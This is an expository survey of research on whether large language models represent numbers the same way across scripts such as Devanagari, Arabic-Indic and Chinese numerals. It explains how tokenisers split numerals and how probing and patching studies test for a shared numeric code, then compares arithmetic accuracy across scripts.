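# Whether language models represent numbers independently of script and tokenisation

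## Numbers, numerals and what independence from notation means

The sum 27 + 15 = 42 has many written forms. It is ٢٧ + ١٥ = ٤٢ in the Arabic-Indic digits common in Arabic text, २७ + १५ = ४२ in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and 二十七 + 十五 = 四十二 in Chinese characters. A person who reads all four scripts recognises the same sum each time, but a large language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, receives four different strings of characters. Nothing in its design links ७ to 7, so it has to learn any such link in training.

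A number is a quantity, such as twenty-seven. A numeral is a written sign for it, so 27, २७ and "twenty-seven" are three numerals for one number. The signs 0 to 9 are Western digits. Chrisomalis, in *Numerical Notation*, prefers "Western" to the usual "Arabic" or "Hindu-Arabic" because the scripts of Hindi and Arabic have their own digits.

If a model treats the four lines as the same sum, something inside it must be the same for all four, but it is not obvious what. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, frame the choice as between a sense of how big numbers are and a set of skills for handling numerals in particular notations. The difference matters in practice because accuracy drops sharply when the same arithmetic appears in less common scripts, as Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. Digits also don't always stand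 for a quantity. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, point out that 911 may be a number or just a string.

### What changes when the notation changes

Comparisons between notations tend to change several things at once. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* analyses the numeral systems people use at separate levels, including the base and the symbols. Studies of language models need to separate these levels too, and also to account for tokenisation, which doesn't affect human readers.

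The simplest change of notation replaces only the digit signs. Writing 1729 as १७२९ keeps the place values, so the १ still stands for one thousand, and a lookup table with ten entries can reverse the change. Reddy and colleagues took 336 arithmetic expressions in Western digits and rewrote them in 20 other scripts without changing the arithmetic.

A change of numeral system can alter a numeral's structure as well as its signs. The numeral 1729 is positional, meaning that a digit's place gives its power of ten. The usual Chinese form, 一千七百二十九, is multiplicative because it writes the thousand (千), the hundred (百) and the ten (十) as separate characters, so it needs seven characters instead of four. English number words work in much the same way. But Chinese also allows 一七二九, a positional string that differs from 1729 only in its digit signs. A result about "Chinese numerals" is therefore hard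 to interpret without knowing which form the experimenters used.

Changing the base can alter every digit of a numeral while keeping the familiar signs and the positional system. In base 8 the places count ones, eights, sixty-fours and five-hundred-and-twelves, so 1729 becomes 3301, because 3 × 512 + 3 × 64 + 0 × 8 + 1 = 1729. Converting one into the other takes arithmetic rather than a table of matching signs. Marjieh and colleagues used bases 4 and 8 to check whether models judge two numbers similar because their values are close or because their digit strings look alike.

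Finally, the same numeral can be split into different tokens. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compared Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, with Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. So 729 is one token for Llama and three for Mistral. Separators can also shift the boundaries within a single model. Reddy and colleagues show that for GPT-4o, the 922 in 922,436.38 is one token, but the 9 and 22 in the Indian form, 9,22,436.38, are separate tokens.

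In practice, script and tokenisation change together. A tokeniser that encodes 729 as one token may need three or more for ७२९, so a model's failure on the Devanagari numeral could come from the unfamiliar signs or from the longer sequence. Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by including script and tokens per digit (the number of tokens in a numeral divided by its number of digits) as distinct factors in one regression.

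### Parts of a model and ways of looking inside

A model cuts its input into tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and a stack of layers then revises that list step by step. The list for a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the standard design as one in which each layer adds to what is already there. In simplified symbols, the state after layer $\ell$ is

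$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what layer $k$ gathers from the tokens in view (attention) and $m_k$ is what it then computes at that token alone.

A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If 1729 is split into the tokens 172 and 9, only the state at the 9 can reflect the whole number. Levy and Geva therefore read a numeral from the state at its last token.

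A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states to recover some property, such as a number's value. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Yuchi and colleagues, who rely on probes, list among their limitations that probing "reveals representation, not usage".

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with Paris and Rome. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, the copied state was enough to produce the difference between the two answers, whereas if it stays Rome, the relevant information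 was elsewhere.

A circuit is the set of internal units that drives a model's answer on some task. Barez and colleagues define it as a network of components and the connections between them. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition, the 1% of units with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They estimate these effects by attribution patching, a linear approximation to the effect of patching each unit, using pairs of prompts such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22.

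### How strict a sameness?

By the loosest standard, a model is independent of notation if it gets as many sums right in one notation as in another. Equal accuracy doesn't show how the model gets them right. De Varda and colleagues observe that any given behaviour is compatible with endless internal mechanisms. A model could score 95% in two scripts using two unrelated procedures, failing on different sums in each.

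To state the stricter standards, let $s$ be a notation, $s(n)$ the numeral for the number $n$ in that notation, and $h(s(n))$ the hidden state at the numeral's last token, at a chosen layer. If $s$ is Devanagari, $s(27)$ is २७.

A number's value is readable in each notation if every notation has some probe $r_s$ that recovers it:

$$r_s(h(s(n))) \approx n$$

This has to hold for numbers left out of the probe's training, since otherwise the probe could memorise a list. The subscript in $r_s$ means that each notation may have its own probe, so a model can meet the condition even if its internal formats for different notations have nothing in common.

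A common readout drops the subscript. One probe $r$ must now satisfy $r(h(s(n))) \approx n$ for every notation $s$.

A linear probe can read numbers correctly in two notations even if the model encodes each notation separately. Suppose the hidden state for a number $n$ is $nu$ when it is written in Western digits and $nv$ when it is written in Devanagari, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The probe $r(h) = (u+v) \cdot h$ returns $n$ for both, because $u \cdot v = 0$. A pooled probe, trained on the two notations together, can learn this function. A transfer probe, trained on Western digits alone, would learn $r(h) = u \cdot h$ and return 0 for every Devanagari numeral. Success by a transfer probe is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared code.

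Failure by a transfer probe is less informative. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes trained only on ordinary decimals or only on scientific notation transferred poorly to the other, and they note that training on one kind of data leaves such probes underdetermined. Many solutions fit the training set equally well, so a probe may use a feature specific to its training notation even when a shared one exists.

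The strictest standard is interchangeability. Write $A(c, x)$ for the model's answer in a context $c$, say "__ + 15 =", when the hidden state $x$ stands in the place of the missing numeral. For two notations $s$ and $t$, the requirement is

$$A(c, h(t(n))) = A(c, h(s(n)))$$

Patching tests this by copying the state for २७ into a run on 27 and checking whether the answer is still 42. But the answer will also stay at 42 if the model doesn't use the state at that layer, in which case the equation holds trivially. A proper test therefore also copies in the state for a different number, such as २८, and checks that the answer changes to 43. If it does, the model's own later layers are acting as a common readout.

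Numerals in different scripts can be interchangeable to a model even if their hidden states differ. A model usually has to track which script it is reading, if only to answer in the right one, so some part of the state should differ between २७ and 27. Researchers can allow for this by swapping only part of the state. *Beyond Language* (2026) tests whether activity from English prompts can replace activity in code and in mathematical notation, and reports that replacing only a selected set of directions preserved 90–96% of the output.

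Each of the three internal standards is stricter than the one before, but a model can meet a demanding one and still fail on accuracy. Yuchi and colleagues asked models with 7–8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time.

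A model can also use the same subspace for two notations while representing each number differently in each notation. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small models on two artificial "languages" with no tokens in common, each with its own sign for every number from 0 to 112. The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The models reached at least 98% accuracy in both languages. The two languages' answers occupied nearly the same subspace, or small set of directions within the hidden state, with an overlap of 0.944 compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Deleting the subspace estimated from one language also cut accuracy in the other by 0.989, close to a total loss. But the same number had a different code in each language. When Riemenschneider and Frank took the state computed for a sum in one language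 and read it through the other language's output tokens, the answer was right 1.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance.

The reason is that addition facts modulo 113 still hold when every number is multiplied by the same nonzero $k$, because $ka + kb = k(a+b)$. They also hold when the labels are shifted, provided the answers shift by twice as much as the numbers being added. These changes give 12,656 relabellings that leave addition intact, so learning addition alone does not require the model to match "three" in one language with "three" in the other. Riemenschneider and Frank then trained further models that also had to pick the larger of two numbers. Only one labelling respects both addition and order. In these models, the codes for matching numbers had an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.843, up from 0.015. Reading across languages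 improved much less, to 12.5%. In the terms above, the addition-only models have equal accuracy and a readable value in each notation, but they fail at the common readout.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) uses "universal" for a format that recurs across different models and across the layers of one model. A format can be universal in this sense whether or not it is the same for numbers written in different scripts.

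### Rival accounts

Four accounts of what happens inside a model compete in this literature, although few papers defend one of them in pure form.

According to the separate-codes account, each notation has its own internal format and perhaps its own circuits, and a model learns arithmetic more or less afresh in each. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe, and reject, a version in which a model divides its hidden-state space into disjoint subspaces, one for each kind of input. The account predicts little overlap between the circuits for "2 + 5" and "two plus five". De Varda and colleagues measured this overlap.

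A model uses a pivot notation if it converts unfamiliar numerals into a familiar notation and then works with that. The pivot might be Western digits or English number words. Wu and colleagues propose that models route many kinds of input through a shared space anchored in their dominant language, so that the representation of "5+3" passes near those of English number words before the model answers. Pivots are hard to identify. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two methods, decoding hidden states into words and checking which language's typical states they resemble, and the two can disagree about the same state.

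A shared decimal-digit code would represent a number by its base-ten digits, whatever the script. Levy and Geva propose such a code for Western numerals, which places each digit $d$ on a circle at $(\cos(2\pi d/10), \sin(2\pi d/10))$. Extended to other scripts, it would map 27, ٢٧ and २७ to the same two points, one for the 2 and one for the 7. With such a code, mistakes should tend to affect single digits. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, Levy and Geva report that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

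A shared magnitude code would instead place every number on a single scale by its size. It would not record the digits, so base 8 and base 10 numerals for the same number would have the same position, and mistakes should be close to the correct value. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) takes the idea from the "mental number line" of human psychology and argues for a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 100 to 200. Other researchers have found a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes the disagreement to method, since some studies measure the overall geometry of the hidden states and others measure how accurately a probe recovers values.

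Some of these accounts can be true together. The pivot account describes how a model processes a numeral, while the digit and magnitude accounts describe the format in which it ends up representing the number. Levy and Geva also allow that a hidden state may contain several redundant representations of one number. A model could convert २७ to 27 in its early layers, then represent both the digits 2 and 7 and the number's approximate size.

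## How numerals in different scripts are turned into tokens

### Characters and bytes

Software has to turn a numeral such as 1729 into tokens before a model can process it, and the characters it starts with depend on the script. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point, usually written in base 16 after "U+". The Western digit 1 is U+0031, the Arabic-Indic ١ is U+0661, the Persian ۱ is U+06F1 and the Devanagari १ is U+0967. Unicode has at least two dozen characters for "one", including superscripts, circled digits and Roman numerals.

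Characters can look alike and still have different code points. The Arabic-Indic ١٧٢٩ and the Persian ۱۷۲۹ have no code points in common, although they are hard to tell apart on a screen because the two sets of digits differ visibly only in 4, 5 and 6.

Most files store code points as bytes using the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for code points up to U+007F, two up to U+07FF and three up to U+FFFF. A Western digit therefore takes one byte, an Arabic-Indic or Persian digit two, and a Devanagari digit or Chinese character three. Letters follow the same pattern. *FLEXITOKENS* (2025) gives one byte per character for Latin script, up to two for Russian and up to three for Telugu.

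In most scripts the digits have consecutive code points. The Arabic-Indic digits, for example, run from U+0660 (٠, 0) to U+0669 (٩, 9). The Unicode Consortium requires this for any set it classes as decimal digits, so a program can convert ٧ to 7 by subtraction. The code points of Chinese numerals are scattered (一, 1, is U+4E00; 二, 2, is U+4E8C; 七, 7, is U+4E03), so converting them takes a lookup table. A language model can't do the subtraction for any script, because it receives tokens whose embeddings are initially unrelated to code points.

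A model receives the digits of ١٧٢٩ in the same order as those of 1729, even though Arabic text runs from right to left. Under the Unicode Consortium's rules, software always stores decimal digits with the most significant first, and Arabic also displays that digit on the left. The Consortium's *Writing Direction and Bidirectional Text FAQ* lists Adlam and N'Ko, two West African scripts that Reddy and colleagues tested, as exceptions that display the most significant digit on the right. The difference affects only the display, so digit order can't explain a gap in accuracy between Western digits and those of any of these scripts.

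### What normalisation merges

Some tokenisers first apply NFKC, a Unicode procedure that replaces certain variants of a character with its standard form. It converts fullwidth digits, which East Asian typography uses to line up numbers with Chinese characters, into Western ones, so １７２９ becomes 1729. The Unicode Consortium also lists bold, superscript, subscript and circled digits among these variants. Converting superscripts can change the meaning of an expression, since 2³ becomes 23.

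NFKC does not change Arabic-Indic, Persian or Devanagari digits, or Chinese numerals, so any link between them and the Western digits has to come from training.

If a tokeniser applies NFKC, fullwidth and Western numerals become identical before the model receives them, so equal performance on the two is not evidence about the model. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 existing tokenisers and lists normalisation among the features that vary between them. OpenAI's definitions for its GPT tokenisers (Glama hosts a copy) have no normalisation step, so fullwidth digits reach those models as characters distinct from Western digits, at three bytes each.

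### Byte-pair encoding and byte fallback

Most current language models get their vocabulary of tokens from byte-pair encoding, a compression method. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how it works. The algorithm starts with single bytes as its only tokens. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenise new text, the software applies the same merges in the same order.

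In Devanagari, a less common script, the numeral १७२९ starts as twelve bytes: E0 A5 A7 for १, E0 A5 AD for ७, E0 A5 A8 for २ and E0 A5 AF for ९. Many other Devanagari characters also begin with E0 A5, so the algorithm is likely to merge those two bytes early, leaving eight tokens. Reducing these to four requires a further merge for each digit, such as E0 A5 with A7. If the digits are rare in the tokeniser's training text, those merges may never happen.

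Choosing tokens by frequency alone also splits Western digits inconsistently. GPT-3's tokeniser had single tokens for some three-digit strings but not others, so two numbers of the same length could split in different places. In Singh and Strouse's example, 710 might have its own token while 711 did not.

Other tokenisers start from whole characters and use bytes only as a fallback. As Altıntaş and colleagues explain, adding the 256 possible bytes to the vocabulary lets a tokeniser represent any character, including those missing from its training text, but falling back to bytes makes sequences longer. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) found that Tekken, a tokeniser with about 131,000 tokens, has none for Oriya, the script used to write the Indian language Odia. Each Odia character therefore takes three tokens, and 1729 in Oriya digits, ୧୭୨୯, would take twelve. Tekken split a 37-character Odia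 sentence into 99 tokens, whereas a tokeniser of the same size designed for Indian scripts split it into 21.

Tokenisers without a fallback replace characters they lack with a single "unknown" token. If ७ and ८ are both missing, they become the same token and no model could tell them apart.

Byte tokens preserve the digit, but the model has to combine them to identify it. According to Compart, a reference site for character data, the Arabic-Indic ٦ is the byte D9 followed by A6. All ten Arabic-Indic digits start with D9, so A6 distinguishes the six from the others. But A6 is also the last byte of the Devanagari zero, ० (E0 A5 A6). A model that reads these characters as separate bytes has to learn that A6 completes a six after D9 and a zero after E0 A5.

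### The splitting rule

Most tokenisers split text into pieces with a fixed rule before applying byte-pair encoding. Merges then happen only within each piece, so no learned token can cross a split, as *TokEval* (2026) notes. The rule is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and it usually relies on Unicode categories, where \p{L} matches any letter and \p{N} any number character. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) remarks that earlier rules came into use without much empirical justification.

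In OpenAI's code, the rules for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain \p{N}{1,3}, which matches one to three number characters in a row. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that this part of the GPT-4o rule works from left to right, dividing 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a newer model, gives a rule that contains the same pattern. GPT-2's rule kept runs of digits of any length together.

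The GPT-4o rule treats numerals in different scripts alike if Unicode puts their characters in class N. This class contains decimal digits (Nd), letterlike numbers (Nl) such as the special Roman numeral characters, and other numbers (No). Arabic-Indic, Persian, Devanagari and fullwidth digits all belong to Nd, so the rule cuts १७२९ after the third digit, as it does 1729.

The rule does not treat 一, 二 and 三 as numbers, because Unicode puts Chinese characters in the category Lo, "other letters". The Unicode Consortium excludes the Chinese digits from its decimal digits because their code points are not consecutive. The same characters also appear in ordinary words, so software needs context to determine whether 一 is a number. The GPT-4o rule handles them as letters, so it does not split 一七二九 into groups of three, and it keeps 一千七百二十九 in one piece too.

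Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so nothing separates a Chinese numeral from the words next to it either. One of Reddy and colleagues' prompts includes 三百八十二万六千九百九十五除以五十四万九千二百零七, or 3,826,995 divided by 549,207. All 25 characters, including the two for "divided by", form a single piece. A token could therefore in principle contain the end of a number and the start of the next word. The rule makes this impossible for Western or Devanagari digits.

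The one exception among the Chinese digits is 〇, the round zero of positional numerals, which belongs to Nl and so counts as a number character. The rule therefore splits 二〇二六 (2026) into 二, 〇 and 二六, but leaves 一七二九 whole.

The rule sets only an upper limit on how many digits a token can hold. *TokEval* trained tokenisers under a rule that allowed groups of three digits, using the Unigram algorithm, which starts from a large set of candidate tokens and removes the least useful. None of the resulting vocabularies had a token with more than one digit. Likewise, GPT-4o's rule permits a single token for ७२९, but the tokeniser will have one only if that string was frequent enough in its training text.

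### 1729 in seven notations

The table shows the same number in each notation. ByT5 reads every byte as one token, so its token count equals the number of bytes. GPT-4o's count is exact for Western digits, because its vocabulary has a token for every string of up to three of them. For the other notations, its count is given as a range. The minimum is the number of pieces the code splits the numeral into, since each piece needs at least one token, and the maximum is the number of bytes in the numeral.

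| Notation | Numeral | Code points (U+) | Bytes per character | ByT5 tokens | Pieces in GPT-4o | GPT-4o tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1729 | 0031 0037 0032 0039 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Arabic-Indic | ١٧٢٩ | 0661 0667 0662 0669 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Persian | ۱۷۲۹ | 06F1 06F7 06F2 06F9 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Devanagari | १७२९ | 0967 096D 0968 096F | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 to 12 |
| Fullwidth | １７２９ | FF11 FF17 FF12 FF19 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 to 12 |
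| Chinese, positional | 一七二九 | 4E00 4E03 4E8C 4E5D | 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 to 12 |
| Chinese, multiplicative | 一千七百二十九 | 4E00 5343 4E03 767E 4E8C 5341 4E5D | 3 | 21 | 1 | 1 to 21 |

The number of tokens a numeral takes, within the range possible for its notation, depends on the tokeniser's merges. A tokeniser with a token for each Devanagari digit but none for longer digit sequences would split १७२९ into four tokens. That is twice as many as GPT-4o uses for 1729, but the same number as a model that splits Western numerals digit by digit. For the multiplicative Chinese numeral, the number of tokens per digit also depends on whether 千, 百 and 十 count as digits.

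### How current models divide Western digits

Current model families split numbers into tokens in two main ways. Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit, so 1729 becomes 1, 7, 2 and 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro shares Gemma's tokeniser, as Reddy and colleagues note. GPT-4o and Llama 3 allow up to three digits per token, so 1729 becomes 172 and 9. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that OpenAI's open models and the newer Llama versions likewise have an individual token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen uses single digits.

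Anthropic doesn't publish the tokeniser for its Claude models, but it offers a service that counts tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used this service on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, adding a number to "I ate" one digit at a time. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on to the fortieth. This is consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, but Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, and they don't show where the token boundaries fall. In 2024, Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 among the models that left number tokens entirely to byte-pair encoding.

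A few developers group digits from the right, as people do with thousands separators. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokeniser that splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so that each three-digit token always covers the same place values. It would split 1729 into 1 and 729. In GPT-4o, the first token of both 1729 and 17290 is 172, but it stands for 172 tens in the first number and 172 hundreds in the second. Arcee chose to group from the right because Singh and Strouse found that the direction of grouping affects accuracy in addition.

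These policies also determine whether the number of tokens shows how many digits a number has. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counted tokens on either side of 100. Gemma and Qwen use two tokens for 99 and three for 100, while Llama 3 uses one token for each number. A model whose tokeniser splits every digit could use the token count as a cue to a number's size, but in another script only if the tokeniser splits that script's digits in the same way.

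### How common each script's digits are

How often a model encounters a script's digits depends on its training data. Reddy and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 documents from each of four widely used corpora (the Pile, RedPajama, OSCAR and FineWeb2). They extracted the digits, sorted them by script and averaged the proportions. Western digits made up 72.4%, a category labelled "Perso-Arabic" 12.2%, Devanagari 9.1% and Bengali 1.4%. Every other script made up less than 1%, including Thai (0.4%), Chinese (0.3%) and Tamil (0.1%). Balinese, Javanese and Osmanya digits registered as zero.

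The 12.2% probably includes Arabic-Indic digits as well as Persian ones. Reddy and colleagues used Persian for their Perso-Arabic prompts, but they give no separate share for Arabic-Indic digits, and all the scripts they left out add up to just 0.9%. If Arabic-Indic digits were among those scripts, they would have to be very rare in these corpora, which seems unlikely given how much Arabic text the web contains.

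The Chinese figure is harder to interpret. It is lower than the 0.7% for Khmer, although far more people write Chinese. One reason is that Chinese writers often use Western digits, which the Unicode Consortium describes as very common in China and Japan. The count also depends on what qualifies as a digit. Chinese numerals are not Unicode decimal digits, so a search for those would miss them, while a search for the characters themselves would also count every 一 in an ordinary word. Reddy and colleagues do not describe how they handled this.

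The researchers call their analysis coarse, and the percentages don't describe the training data of any particular model. They sampled the same number of documents from each corpus, regardless of its size. FineWeb2 covers languages other than English, so non-Western digits are probably rarer in mostly English training data than these averages suggest.

### Script, rarity and fragmentation

The numerals 1729 and १७२९ differ in more than their signs. In the sampled corpora, Devanagari digits are about eight times rarer than Western ones, and the Devanagari numeral has three times as many bytes. Rarity and fragmentation are linked, because byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences. Digits that seldom appear in a tokeniser's training text tend to remain in fragments, and a model trained on similar text gets little training on those fragments. If a model is less accurate on १७२९ than on 1729,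 the cause could therefore be the lack of training, the unfamiliar signs or the longer sequence. Reddy and colleagues' regression on script and tokens per digit can separate these causes only to the extent that they vary independently across the sampled scripts.

The number of tokens a text is split into depends on the tokeniser as well as the script. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the same South Asian texts in their native scripts and in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the Latin version needed 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens. With Sarvam-1, whose tokeniser targets Indian languages, it needed 1.55 to 1.86 times as many for the nine languages of India written in scripts of the Devanagari family. These figures are for running text, not numerals, but they show that the same script can need more tokens than Latin letters in one model and fewer in another.

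Numerals that rarely appear as digits in calculations are usually rare in text as well, but Chinese numerals are an exception. 一 and 二 are common characters, so a tokeniser trained on Chinese text is likely to have a token for each, and a model will have seen those tokens many times, though much less often as digits in a calculation. A model could therefore fail on 一七二九 even if none of its characters is split, because it has had little training in treating those tokens as digits.

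Fullwidth digits would make a useful comparison for Devanagari in a model that doesn't apply NFKC. Both take three bytes per digit, and the GPT-4o rule cuts both in the same places. Their frequencies and merges may still differ, so an experimenter would have to check that the two numerals are split into the same number of tokens.

A cleaner approach is to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues did this with 14 models of about one billion parameters, using the same architecture, the same starting values for shared tokens and the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The amount of training text still varied, because each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the ByT5 tokeniser and 471 for Gemma 2's. As a check, they trained four more models on equal amounts of text.

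## Behavioural tests: the same arithmetic in different scripts

The most direct way to test whether a model's arithmetic is independent of notation is to give it the same calculation in different scripts and compare its answers. Reddy and colleagues did this in 21 scripts, including Western digits. Large models could convert numerals from most of these scripts into Western digits, often without error, but their accuracy fell steeply when they calculated with the same numerals.

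### Identifying, translating and calculating

The researchers began with 500 calculations, split equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They dropped 109 whose numbers were so large that every model in a preliminary trial failed, and 55 more that didn't suit a parallel experiment on decimal marks and separators. The remaining 336 have operands of four to eight digits, some of them decimals. Many scripts have no standard signs for the operations, so the prompts use words such as "plus" and "divided by". With Western digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well whether the operations were written as words or symbols.

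Reddy and colleagues tested four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small ones with four to eight billion parameters. Each model had to name the script of 30 expressions in each of the 21 scripts, convert ten numbers from each of the 20 non-Western scripts into Western digits, and work out the 336 calculations in every script.

The large models did well on the first two tasks. They named the script correctly 94–96% of the time, and in ten scripts, including Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, all four converted every number correctly. Reddy and colleagues report average accuracy on this second task of between 77% (Llama) and 92% (Claude), although the scores they list for individual scripts average 82–94%. Failures were concentrated in a few scripts. Claude correctly converted 7% of numbers in Osmanya, a rare script for Somali, and several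 models confused it with Osage, an unrelated North American script with a similar name. Llama correctly converted 20% of the Chinese numbers and Gemini 37%.

For the calculations, the researchers first changed only the digits and left the rest of the prompt in English. Depending on the model, average accuracy was about 66–87% lower in the non-Western scripts than in Western digits, and Gemini did worst.

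Three of the small models averaged 4% or less at translating numbers from other scripts. But Llama 3.1 8B converted every number correctly in eight scripts, including Devanagari, Tamil and Khmer, and Gemma 3 4B did so in two. Like the other small models, both did very badly on the calculations under every prompt, so the gap between translating and calculating also appears in small models.

For both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the translation score matches the identification score in all 20 scripts, even though the two tasks used different items. Some scores, such as 93%, are also impossible on ten numbers unless the researchers ran the test more than once. Reddy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between the two tasks and conclude that most translation errors begin with a failure to recognise the script. That conclusion is less reliable if some scores were entered in the wrong column.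 The evidence for the gap is stronger, because it also appears in Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.3, whose two sets of scores differ.

### Why translating well might not be enough

Ten numbers per script is a small sample. A model that converts only three numbers in four correctly would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. But Claude had perfect scores in 18 scripts, or at least 180 numbers, which is very unlikely unless it converts well over 95% of such numbers correctly. A calculation has two operands, so conversion errors this rare would lower its accuracy by a few percentage points at most, which can't explain a fall of two thirds or more.

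Someone who has just learned the Devanagari digits could convert २७ + १५ to 27 + 15, add the numbers and convert 42 back to ४२. Claude appears able to do the first step and, in Western digits, the second. In the translation task, the model only has to convert the digits and write them out. In the calculation task, the prompt included the instruction "respond ONLY with the answer", so a model that doesn't reason before answering has to convert, calculate and convert back within its hidden states, without writing out the intermediate results. It may be able to convert the digits when the conversion is the answer, but not early enough in its layers for the arithmetic to use the result.

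A second possibility is that models have trouble writing the answer. The prompts required the answer in the script of the question, and Reddy and colleagues tested translation into Western digits but not from them. A model might read १७२९ and calculate correctly, then fail to produce the right Devanagari digits.

Models also have more chances to make a mistake when an answer takes more tokens. If a model picked the wrong token 2% of the time, for example, it would get a seven-digit answer right 94% of the time in three tokens, but only 65% of the time in 21 byte-sized tokens. The researchers also sampled the models' outputs at a temperature of 0.7, so the models sometimes produced a token other than the most likely one. They chose this setting because it helped the models produce rare digits, but it adds random errors to long answers.

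Reddy and colleagues always changed the input and output scripts together. Varying them separately would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered when a model read Devanagari digits but answered in Western ones, the problem would be in writing Devanagari digits; if it stayed low, the problem would be in reading the numbers or calculating with them.

### What helps

Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference, so failure to recognise the digits did not explain the models' errors. Writing the operation in a language that uses the script helped. In the Chinese version, for example, 除以 replaces "divided by". Translating the whole prompt also helped, as did adding a list that matched each digit to its Western equivalent.

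Either explanation fits these gains. A list of digits can help a model read the question, but it also shows which signs to use in the answer. A prompt in Hindi likewise makes Devanagari digits a more natural continuation than Western ones. The Chinese list, as printed, also wrongly gives 亿 as 100,000 instead of 100 million, which could mislead a model on large products.

### Measuring the penalty for each script

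To estimate how much each factor mattered, Reddy and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability $p$ that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. In symbols,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{script}} + \beta_{\text{operation}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} + \beta_D D + \beta_T T + u_{\text{model}} + v_{\text{problem}}$$

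where $D$ is the total number of digits in the operands and $T$ is the number of tokens per digit. The last two terms make the model "mixed". They let some language models be better than others overall, and some problems harder than others, which matters because the same 336 problems recur in every script. The baseline is addition in Western digits with an English prompt.

The coefficients are changes in log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds of a correct answer by its exponential. For Devanagari, $e^{-1.995}$ is about 0.14, so the odds are about a seventh of those for Western digits, all else in the regression being equal. The last column of the table shows the effect of each change on a problem that a model solves 80% of the time at baseline.

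| Change from the baseline | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian digits | −1.287 | 0.28 | 52% |
| Devanagari digits | −1.995 | 0.14 | 35% |
| Bengali digits | −2.189 | 0.11 | 31% |
| Thai digits | −2.233 | 0.11 | 30% |
| Tamil digits | −3.406 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Chinese numerals | −3.544 | 0.03 | 10% |
| One more token per digit | −0.198 | 0.82 | 77% |
| Multiplication instead of addition | −1.136 | 0.32 | 56% |

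All 15 scripts in the regression have a significant penalty, and even the smallest, for Persian, is larger than the penalty for multiplication. Penalties tend to be larger for scripts whose digits were rarer in the sampled corpora, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Kannada is the main exception, since its digits are rare but its penalty is close to Devanagari's.

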